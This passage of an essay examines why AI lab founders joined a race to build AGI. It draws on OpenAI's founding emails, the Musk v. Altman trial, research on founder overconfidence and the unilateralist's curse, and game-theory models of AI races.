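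Musk gave no evidence for that description in the email. It has some basis if Hassabis did hope for one careful lab with a long lead, but Hassabis and his co-founders had also asked for a board to oversee their work, which people who want to rule the world would be unlikely to do. Three days earlier, when he guessed at DeepMind's chances, Musk had written that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be good advice for an ordinary company, but if two AI labs both follow it, each will hurry to beat a rival it overestimates.

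### Who would control AGI if OpenAI won

By 2017 OpenAI needed much more money. Sutskever told Musk that most progress came from running very large experiments quickly, and that a lab now needed a computer cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, which forced them to decide who would control it.

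Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. Brockman understood him to want 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They warned Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but they no longer felt they could rely on that. In the negotiations he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also said he hated being one.

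They then applied OpenAI's case against DeepMind to Musk. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and told him it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could find a different structure. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest protection. They answered that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so leaving wouldn't stop it.

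This is a stronger argument than Altman's of 2015 because it applies to anyone, however good their intentions, and doesn't depend on the founders being better people than Hassabis. Sutskever and Brockman still assumed that OpenAI should try to build AGI, and that some arrangement of boards and shares could prevent any one person from controlling it.

They questioned Altman's motives as well. They couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The published emails don't include an answer from him, only a one-line reply that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Nine minutes after the letter, Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying.

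The letter is unusually good evidence of motive, because sending it risked their largest donor's support and their own prospects. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire if that let them work with Musk, but they would not accept terms that gave him a path to sole control. They wanted to prevent a dictatorship, but they admitted that the hope of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from raising the problem sooner.

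Musk still judged OpenAI mainly by its position against Google. In January 2018 he wrote that it was on "a path of certain failure", and he left the board the next month. Brockman replied to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. Arthur Compton had set a similar limit on the race against Germany. But Brockman's remark came under a heading about the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he may have both meant it and seen that it was useful. The same email proposed growing from about 40 people to 900 by the end of 2020.

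### The proposals to cooperate

In the same year as the fight over control, Page Hedley gave OpenAI's executives a presentation on averting an arms race. In one account, he suggested a coalition of labs, but Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which draws on the *New Yorker*'s reporting, describes a proposal for an international body to cooperate on AI safety.

Brockman was unimpressed, according to Futurism, and instead considered playing world powers such as China and Russia against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Staff came to call this the "countries plan". Hedley summarised Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" and recalled his dismay that the company might sell Vladimir Putin what could be the most destructive technology ever invented. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma.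 Each government would feel it had to pay in case the others did, even though all would be safer if none did.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", while former employees stood by it. The plan is now defunct, and companies discuss plenty of bad ideas they never carry out. For the replacement argument, it matters more that somebody inside OpenAI proposed an alternative to racing and that the executives seem to have spent little effort on it.

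The idea had support at the time. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discussed a published principle that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever had all signed the list of principles that included it. But suspicion made even modest cooperation difficult. By January 2018 an industry body, the Partnership on AI, already existed, and Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

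In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, which warned of a race late in AGI's development "without time for adequate safety precautions". In it, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the promise from the published Charter, alongside a description of the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each developer believes it is in its interest to defect.

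The promise shows that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger of a race and thought a lab could drop out of one. But it left OpenAI to decide which rivals were value-aligned, and the founders' private remarks suggest that DeepMind, the obvious candidate, would have struggled to qualify. It also applied only when such a rival was close to winning. Until then OpenAI would keep racing, because the same Charter said that it had to be at the cutting edge and that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

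### Musk v. Altman

Many of these letters are public because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business behind his back. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and undo the company's for-profit structure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also wanted Altman removed, and argues that the trial revealed the flaws and outsize ambitions of the few billionaires steering the technology.

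After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. Because the verdict was only about whether he sued in time, it doesn't show whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise to Musk, or whether any of the three men was sincere about safety.

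The exhibits are more useful than the verdict, but they have limits. Each side wanted to make the other look bad, and OpenAI published some of the emails to answer Musk. Some passages are blacked out. The founders also settled a lot by phone or in person, so they may have had long, unrecorded arguments about whether anyone could stop AI. The emails are best read as evidence of what worried the founders when they wrote to one another, and on that they are fairly consistent. The founders wrote much more often about their fear that the wrong person would control AGI than about whether anyone could control it at all.

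### Did the people who feared AGI start the race?

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that if OpenAI is doing research that leads towards superintelligence, its existence makes an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and sharing the results makes it easier for others to join in. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that a lab that couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it at much larger scale. He thought OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, which could pay for it.

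In 2011, Legg told Kruel that too few researchers were worried about AI, but that by the time many were, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

Later events support the accusation. According to *Book review*, labs were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby thinks the incentives for caution collapsed once the public took to ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on his lawn. Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and Hassabis has an interest in making OpenAI look like the aggressor.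 Even so, OpenAI had been founded to stop Google from winning, and its release of ChatGPT gave Google a strong reason to hurry.

The founders' best defence is that AGI was coming anyway. Google had bought DeepMind almost two years before OpenAI launched, and it had a second large AI group, Google Brain. Sutskever argued in July 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Karpathy thought the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. If they were right, chips would keep getting faster and somebody would eventually try the old ideas on them, so no small group of founders was essential.

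This is a good argument that someone would have built very capable AI eventually. It is a poor argument that they would have done so just as soon. It also doesn't show that adding a competitor was wise, because OpenAI did not replace Google in the way that one chemist replaces another. Suppose that whoever gets to AGI first determines what happens, and let p be the probability that the new lab gets there first. Founding it then lowers the risk of catastrophe only if

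p × risk if the new lab wins + (1 − p) × risk if Google wins a race < risk if Google builds AGI without a race

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the new lab wins, 15 per cent if Google builds AGI at its own pace, and 20 per cent if Google wins after hurrying. The new lab then lowers the risk only if it has a better than even chance of winning. Musk's private estimates were far lower. In February 2018 he thought that even with Tesla's money the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, and that December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without drastic changes at "0%. Not 1%."

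He turned out to be badly wrong about OpenAI's prospects. A lab can also do some good without winning. Brockman hoped that OpenAI would keep other developers "honest and open" by setting an example, and if that made Google more careful, even a small chance of winning could be enough to justify the lab. But this argument requires the good example to outweigh the added pressure, and the founders never showed in these letters that it would.

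The accusation seems fair about the pace of the race but too strong about its origin. Google had the money, the computers and a commercial reason to build advanced AI whether or not Musk and Altman were afraid of it. Musk and Altman added a second well-funded lab, assuming that nobody could slow the first one down, and made little attempt to test that assumption. In 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk did much the same again by founding another competitor, xAI.

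## The hero motive: why founders trust themselves with the technology

Musk said in July 2023 that he started xAI because AGI now looked likely, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant". Fortune (2023) quotes him as adding that a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome, and that nobody should want one company to dominate AI. Two years later, while demonstrating xAI's chatbot Grok 4, he gave a rather different reason. According to Fortune (2025), he predicted that AI would probably be good for humanity, but said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the chance that it wouldn't be, and that he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

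Someone could start an AI company because they want to influence the outcome or because they want to watch it. The hero motive mixes at least three wishes: to save people, to make a great discovery, and to keep power from a worse person. Different outcomes would satisfy each wish. A founder who only wants to save people should be content if a rival does it well, but one who wants to make the discovery would be disappointed that somebody else had made it. A founder who mainly fears a tyrant should be happy if nobody builds the technology.

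### Saving people, making the discovery and stopping a tyrant

Altman talks most openly about saving people. In a September 2025 post, *Abundant Intelligence*, he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or tutor every student on earth. If computing power is scarce, he wrote, society will have to pick one, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". This is a reason to want powerful AI, but not a reason for OpenAI in particular to build it, since patients wouldn't care which company had cured them. To conclude that their own company should build it, a founder also has to believe that rivals would do the job worse or much later.

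It is easier to see why someone who wants to make a discovery would do the work themselves. According to the *New Yorker*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then at Google, in 2015 why he continued with research that he expected people to misuse. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had told Rotblat much the same thing. Altman has called the work behind ChatGPT "the greatest story of human ingenuity I have ever seen". Fortune (2023) reported that Musk told an audience that year that xAI's overarching purpose was "just trying to understand the universe". He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that a very curious AI would find people interesting enough to keep around.

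In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He said that the risk was not zero but that he had decided to look on the bright side, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). When she asked whether he still believed the figure, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe and said his philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride".

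He also said he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, which is the replacement argument. But he added that he sometimes thinks, if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance. If he means that, the replacement argument isn't his main reason for building AI, since he might keep building even if he could stop everyone else.

The fear of a worse person is the best documented of the three, because it appears throughout the founders' emails from 2015 to 2017. Musk had a more specific reason to distrust Google than those emails give, because he had argued about AI with its co-founder, Larry Page. According to an account quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, Page expected different kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity,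 and Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours humans over digital life. If the account is fair to Page, Musk had a reason besides vanity to think he would be more careful than Page.

Founders still express this fear, as Amodei did on CNN. Altman wrote in September 2026 that it could be extremely dystopian if one person or company used AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else", quoted in The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. Each of them can name somebody he wouldn't trust with the technology, and some of those people run the other labs.

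### Altman and the ring of power

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It bounced off and hurt nobody. In a blog post responding to the attack, Altman tried to explain why there had been so much "Shakespearean drama" between the AI companies. "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it", he wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He compared the effect to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its wearer dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who handles it. He applied the comparison to "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not to AGI itself, and said it "makes people do crazy things".

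A founder can be dangerous without being greedy. Someone who sincerely believes that only they can be trusted with AGI has a reason to cut corners, break promises and push out colleagues, because they think anything that slows them down helps someone worse. In Tolkien's story, the wizard Gandalf sees a similar danger in himself. He refuses a ring of great power because he would want to use it to do good, and he expects that wish to corrupt him.

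Altman's post is less clear about whether he thinks he has been affected. He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" and admitted mistakes. But according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, he also said he was proud of having resisted Musk's push for one-sided control of OpenAI. This account, in which Musk wants the ring and Altman keeps it from him, may be accurate, but someone who wanted the ring himself would probably remember events the same way.

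Altman's solution was "for no one to have the ring". He wanted to share the technology broadly and keep democratic institutions in control, with OpenAI as "a voice and a stakeholder" without all the power. PC Gamer questioned why an unelected leader should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to democratise AI. That August, he said that the current fight was between AI authoritarianism and liberty. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI keeps its models proprietary, so governments and outside researchers can't inspect how they work.

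But sharing access to AI is different from sharing control of it. Hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides what to train next, when to release it and what it will refuse to do. Giving everyone the model itself would spread control much further, though Musk's correspondent warned in 2016 that this could help the least scrupulous developer. Altman may be right that a middle way exists, but he has not explained how users or voters could overrule OpenAI on a decision its leaders thought was vital.

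### How well do founders judge their own chances?

Psychologists and economists have hardly studied the founders of AI labs, but they have studied people who start ordinary businesses. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. The owners gave the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

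| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Gave odds of 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Gave odds of 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last more than five years under the same owner. So the owners were optimistic even about businesses like theirs, and much more so about their own. About 68 per cent thought their business had better odds than similar ones, and only 5 per cent thought it had worse. Owners with little education, experience or capital were about as confident as those with more.

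Most of these owners had been in business for several months when they answered. Cooper and colleagues think the owners may have been talking up a decision they had already made, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering. If so, the survey doesn't show that overconfidence made them start. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that optimism may have helped the owners by keeping them going through sixty-hour weeks.

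The comparison with AI founders is imperfect. Nearly half of the businesses were in retail, and a shopkeeper who gives 10-in-10 odds of success is not much like AI founders such as Amodei, who talk openly about the risk of catastrophe. The hero motive depends on a comparison with rivals, so the more relevant finding is that owners rated themselves far above others in the same position.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested that kind of comparison in an experiment published in 1999. Each player had $10 and decided in each round whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight winners. The winners shared $50, and any other entrants lost their $10. The experimenters ranked entrants at random in half of the rounds, and by skill at puzzles or a quiz on sport and current events in the other half. More people entered when skill decided the ranking, and entry was highest in sessions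 where the invitation had said that skill would affect pay. Those volunteers seemed to forget that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect.

Someone who founds an AI lab because they are unusually worried about safety could be making the same mistake. They assume their competitors have only an average level of worry, but the other founders may well have started their labs for the same reason.

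The experiment has not held up well. Six of its eight sessions had only male players. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated it with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking led to too much entry. Self-selection reduced entry instead of increasing it, because the women who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter entered less often than the men. This was sensible, since they did worse on the quiz. In another experiment, with the neutral task of adding up numbers, overconfidence made no difference to entry. It is only a guess that the original result could still apply to founders of frontier labs because most of them are men.

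*Overconfidence* describes a 2007 experiment by Don Moore and colleagues, in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. People tend to know that a hard task is hard for them but forget that it is hard for everyone else too. In 2010 AGI looked about as hard as a task can be, so this result would lead us to expect too few founders rather than too many, and there were very few. It may fit the later entrants better, because by 2017 AGI had begun to look more like a problem that money could solve.

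### Self-serving judgement and moral licensing

Founders also have to judge what is right, and they have a personal stake in the answer. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published a test of how such a stake affects judgement. They gave pairs of students the documents from a lawsuit about a road accident in Texas. One student in each pair acted for the injured motorcyclist and the other for the driver, and both lost money if they failed to agree on a settlement. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the documents, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with only 6 per cent of those who learned their roles afterwards.

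Both groups had the same papers and incentives. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how the students read the evidence, and they probably didn't notice. AI founders nearly always weigh new evidence about danger after they have taken a side. Someone who already runs a lab, with staff to pay and rivals to beat, is in the same position as the students who knew their roles first, and so is a critic who has spent twenty years predicting disaster.

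Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good, or have just been reminded of their own goodness, feel freer to behave badly. In a 2009 study by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, students wrote a short story about themselves using either flattering words, such as "generous" and "kind", or neutral ones. Those who used the flattering words later gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral ones. A founder who gives away a fortune or hires a large safety team might similarly feel entitled to take risks that would look reckless in anyone else.

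There is too little evidence to rely on this idea. The 2009 study had only 46 participants, split among three groups. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce results from the study and failed each time. When they combined 91 studies of licensing in 2015, they found a fairly small average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott later reanalysed that collection to allow for the fact that journals tend to publish positive results. They found a much smaller effect, which was about zero under one of their methods.

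### The unilateralist's curse

A group can make a terrible decision even if none of its members is biased. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. All of them want to do good, and most think it is too dangerous to publish the details, but the most optimistic one disagrees and decides for everybody by mentioning the discovery at a conference.

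Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, and that its true value is −1. Several people each estimate the value independently. Their errors are random, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and average out to zero. Anyone who thinks that the value is above zero goes ahead. To make this mistake, a person has to overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With n people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

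1 − (1 − 0.16)ⁿ

If each person independently has about a 16 per cent chance of deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 58 per cent for five people and about 97 per cent for twenty. If the same five people, with the same information and good intentions, followed a majority vote, they would go ahead only about 3 per cent of the time.

The curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than their own estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think that people who could act alone should make a similar correction. Before acting, such people can share their reasons with the others, ask why everyone else has declined and treat that as evidence, or follow the group's judgement even if they still disagree. In the example, each of the five would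 have to act only if their estimate exceeded roughly 0.8, instead of zero, to bring the chance of a mistake back down to 16 per cent.

AI development fits this pattern in part. Many capable people have thought about AGI since 2010 and decided not to build it, some because they thought it was too dangerous. The public had no vote, and Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies unilaterally, without people's consent. A founder who thinks they can make AGI safe, when other well-informed people think nobody can yet, should at least wonder whether their own judgment is the most mistaken.

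The founders' situation differs from this model in several ways. Their errors aren't independent, since they read the same books and often know one another. If everyone makes the same error, five people are no more likely to go ahead than one, and a vote wouldn't help either. A founder also needs investors, employees and customers to go along with building AGI. They act as extra judges, but most of them judge whether the company will make money rather than whether AGI will kill everyone. Finally, the curse does no harm if the project is good. If its true value were +1, a single person would go ahead 84 per cent of the time, and at least one of five almost certainly would. Leaders who think AGI is worth the risk will say it is such a project.

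The curse also partly supports the replacement argument. If twenty groups could build a dangerous system, one of them probably will, so each has some reason to think its own restraint won't prevent that. But this doesn't show that the founder would be the safer developer, and the people keen to go ahead are the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

### Why join a race you think is deadly?

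Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger from superintelligence, argue that building it with anything like current methods would kill everyone (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025). That makes it hard to see why anyone would try, since the builders would die too. They try to explain this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, and say that parts of their explanation are guesswork.

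Yudkowsky and Soares don't think cynicism explains why most people work at the labs. A cynical researcher may think that OpenAI or Google will probably destroy the world whether or not they take the job, so they might as well enjoy the salary and prestige. Yudkowsky and Soares see some truth in this explanation, and they quote Musk's remarks about being a participant.

They put more weight on habit. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually swap double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A 10 per cent risk is 10,000 times higher, and it applies to everybody. Other fields have also got used to risks they could have reduced. Deaths from anaesthesia stayed at roughly the same rate for more than two decades, until anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut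 the rate about a hundredfold. On this account, anaesthetists had thought their record was good because they compared themselves with surgeons, whose patients suffered complications far more often.

Yudkowsky and Soares also blame ordinary optimism. They compare an AI executive who puts the risk at 20 per cent to a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores other engineers' warnings about the site, and says there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance of problems. They think people give a number like that when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone.

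Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that many executives don't quite believe their own warnings. They may accept the argument in the abstract without imagining their friends and children dead. If Anyone Builds It cites a remark, made before OpenAI was founded, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares see no grief or horror in it, and suspect that the speaker mostly wanted to sound visionary and unworried.

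This could well be true of some people, but it is very hard to test. If a cynic treats calm as a sign that a leader doesn't believe in the danger, and alarm as marketing, nothing the leader says could count as sincere. Some evidence also points the other way, such as Legg's early warnings, which would have impressed hardly anyone at the time, and Coxon's claim about how executives talk in private. People can also joke about things that terrify them, as soldiers and surgeons often do.

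The argument about who was left to start the companies is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they spoke to many of the future leaders beforehand, and that those who fully understood the threat didn't start AI labs, while those who did start them had somehow convinced themselves that it would be fine. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, and it doesn't need the premise that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Whatever the true risk is, the people who started labs were probably more hopeful than those who considered starting one and decided against it, though nobody has measured by how much.

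The rest of the account depends heavily on the premise that the danger is close to certain. If it is, the founders are making an extraordinary mistake, and it makes sense to look for a psychological cause. But someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent, and that a rival would raise it to 10, has an ordinary reason to build, and no psychological explanation is needed. The comparison with bridges has a similar weakness, because nobody has to worry that a worse engineer will build the bridge instead.

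### How much does the motive matter?

All of these explanations infer founders' motives from a distance, and neither the experiments on the replacement excuse nor the research on overconfidence can show what a particular founder is thinking. Musk's own account is more direct. He told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention". He was on bad terms with Altman, so he had a reason to call OpenAI a mistake, but he was admitting to a mistake of his own. He concluded that he could either be sad about it or "join the club", even though his first attempt to make the race safer by entering it had, by his own account, sped it up.

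Before he ran an AI company of this kind, Musk warned about the danger of AI developers trusting themselves with the technology. TechRadar's *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* quotes him comparing them to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is "sure he can control the demon", and saying that it doesn't work out.

Heroic motives can still be good. Rotblat must have thought his own choices mattered when he left Los Alamos and later helped found Pugwash, and the world is better for it. People who don't believe they can make a difference rarely take on difficult problems. The hero motive can also lead someone to stop building a technology. In 2000, Yudkowsky helped found the organisation that became MIRI because he wanted to bring about superintelligence himself. He changed his mind when he concluded he didn't know how to make it safe.

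A bad motive doesn't refute an argument either. If a founder says that a rival is two years from AGI and has no safety team, the founder's motive doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and outsiders can try to check it. Motive matters more when the evidence for a claim is the founder's own judgement. That is often the case with "We will be more careful than they will", because outsiders can't see most of what a lab does. If the heads of five labs each believe that their own lab is the safest, at least four of them are wrong, but each has plenty of reasons to think that the other four are the ones who are mistaken.

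The best response for a founder who takes this seriously is to let people who don't share their optimism check their work. Musk took a step in this direction in the same July 2026 interview, *Elon Musk on AI*, when he proposed that the leading labs give competitors early access to review their new models. Rivals have a strong incentive to look for faults, so their reviews would be a real check on founders' trust in themselves, and a much stronger one if the reviewers could also stop a release.

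## Models of the race: when fear of a rival leads to more risk

Musk thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won the race, and some of OpenAI's founders came to have a similar fear about Musk winning. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much danger such fears add, even when everyone in the race would rather be careful.

### Racing to the precipice

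*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, was published before OpenAI was founded. It describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

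A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Arthur Compton's enmity even towards Nazi Germany must have been below 1, since he would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

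overtaking: just under s − d

staying behind: s × (1 − e)

Overtaking is better only if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for this case. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

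| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The top row is so bad because the teams keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. If the leader starts with a safety level of 0.6, the follower cuts its own to just under 0.4 and moves ahead, since it gets nothing by losing. The leader cuts its safety in response, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.2. To overtake now, the follower would have to drop all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

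The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows. Only how much the teams mind losing changes, and that is enough to turn a harmless project into one that will probably end in disaster.

The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the condition s > d/e depends only on the follower's. A leader with no enmity still ends up at 0.2 if its rival would do almost anything to avoid losing. So a safety-minded company needs a lead that is large relative to how much its rivals fear losing to it. Hassabis's hope of slowing down near the end depended on having such a lead.

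### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. If μ is close to 0, cutting corners decides the race and teams take no precautions. The table applies their formulas to two sets of invented values.

| What each team knows | 2 teams (e = 1, μ = 2) | 5 teams (e = 1, μ = 2) | 2 teams (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 5 teams (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
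|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

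More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Teams without this information have less reason to gamble or hurry. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity, as the middle row of the table shows.

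This doesn't mean that labs should hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and trust is one of the few things in the model that people can deliberately change. They suggest sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. It would also be hard to stop AI companies from knowing about one another's progress, since they publish test results for their new models and poach one another's staff.

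### When the catastrophe cancels out

All the teams in this model have already decided to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that the model doesn't account for the incentives behind that decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026, first circulated in December 2025) explains why people might stay in the race even when the risk of disaster outweighs the prize.

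In Tan's model, two players can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. More time for safety research raises π. At any given moment, the expected payoffs are:

player who deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

player who follows: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because a catastrophe harms the follower as much as the leader, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe would be.

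Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI is worth 100 to the player who deploys it first and nothing to the other, deploying it costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 1,000, and the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The player who deploys first expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the other expects −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather have −130 than −200, so they race.

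Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it covers any AGI worth between 12.5 and 262.5. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead, the upper end would rise to about 2,500 and the lower end would stay at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the region larger without making anyone more reluctant to go first.

Tan contrasts an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. If each side can retaliate, a country that holds back stays safe, so the full expected harm of a war is a reason not to strike first. In an AGI race, holding back doesn't protect anyone from a rival's mistake.

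The result holds only under strong conditions. The winner must take most of the prize, and the catastrophe must be equally bad for both players and equally likely whichever one deploys. Above all, the rival must be certain to deploy if you don't. Tan defends this last condition by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default.

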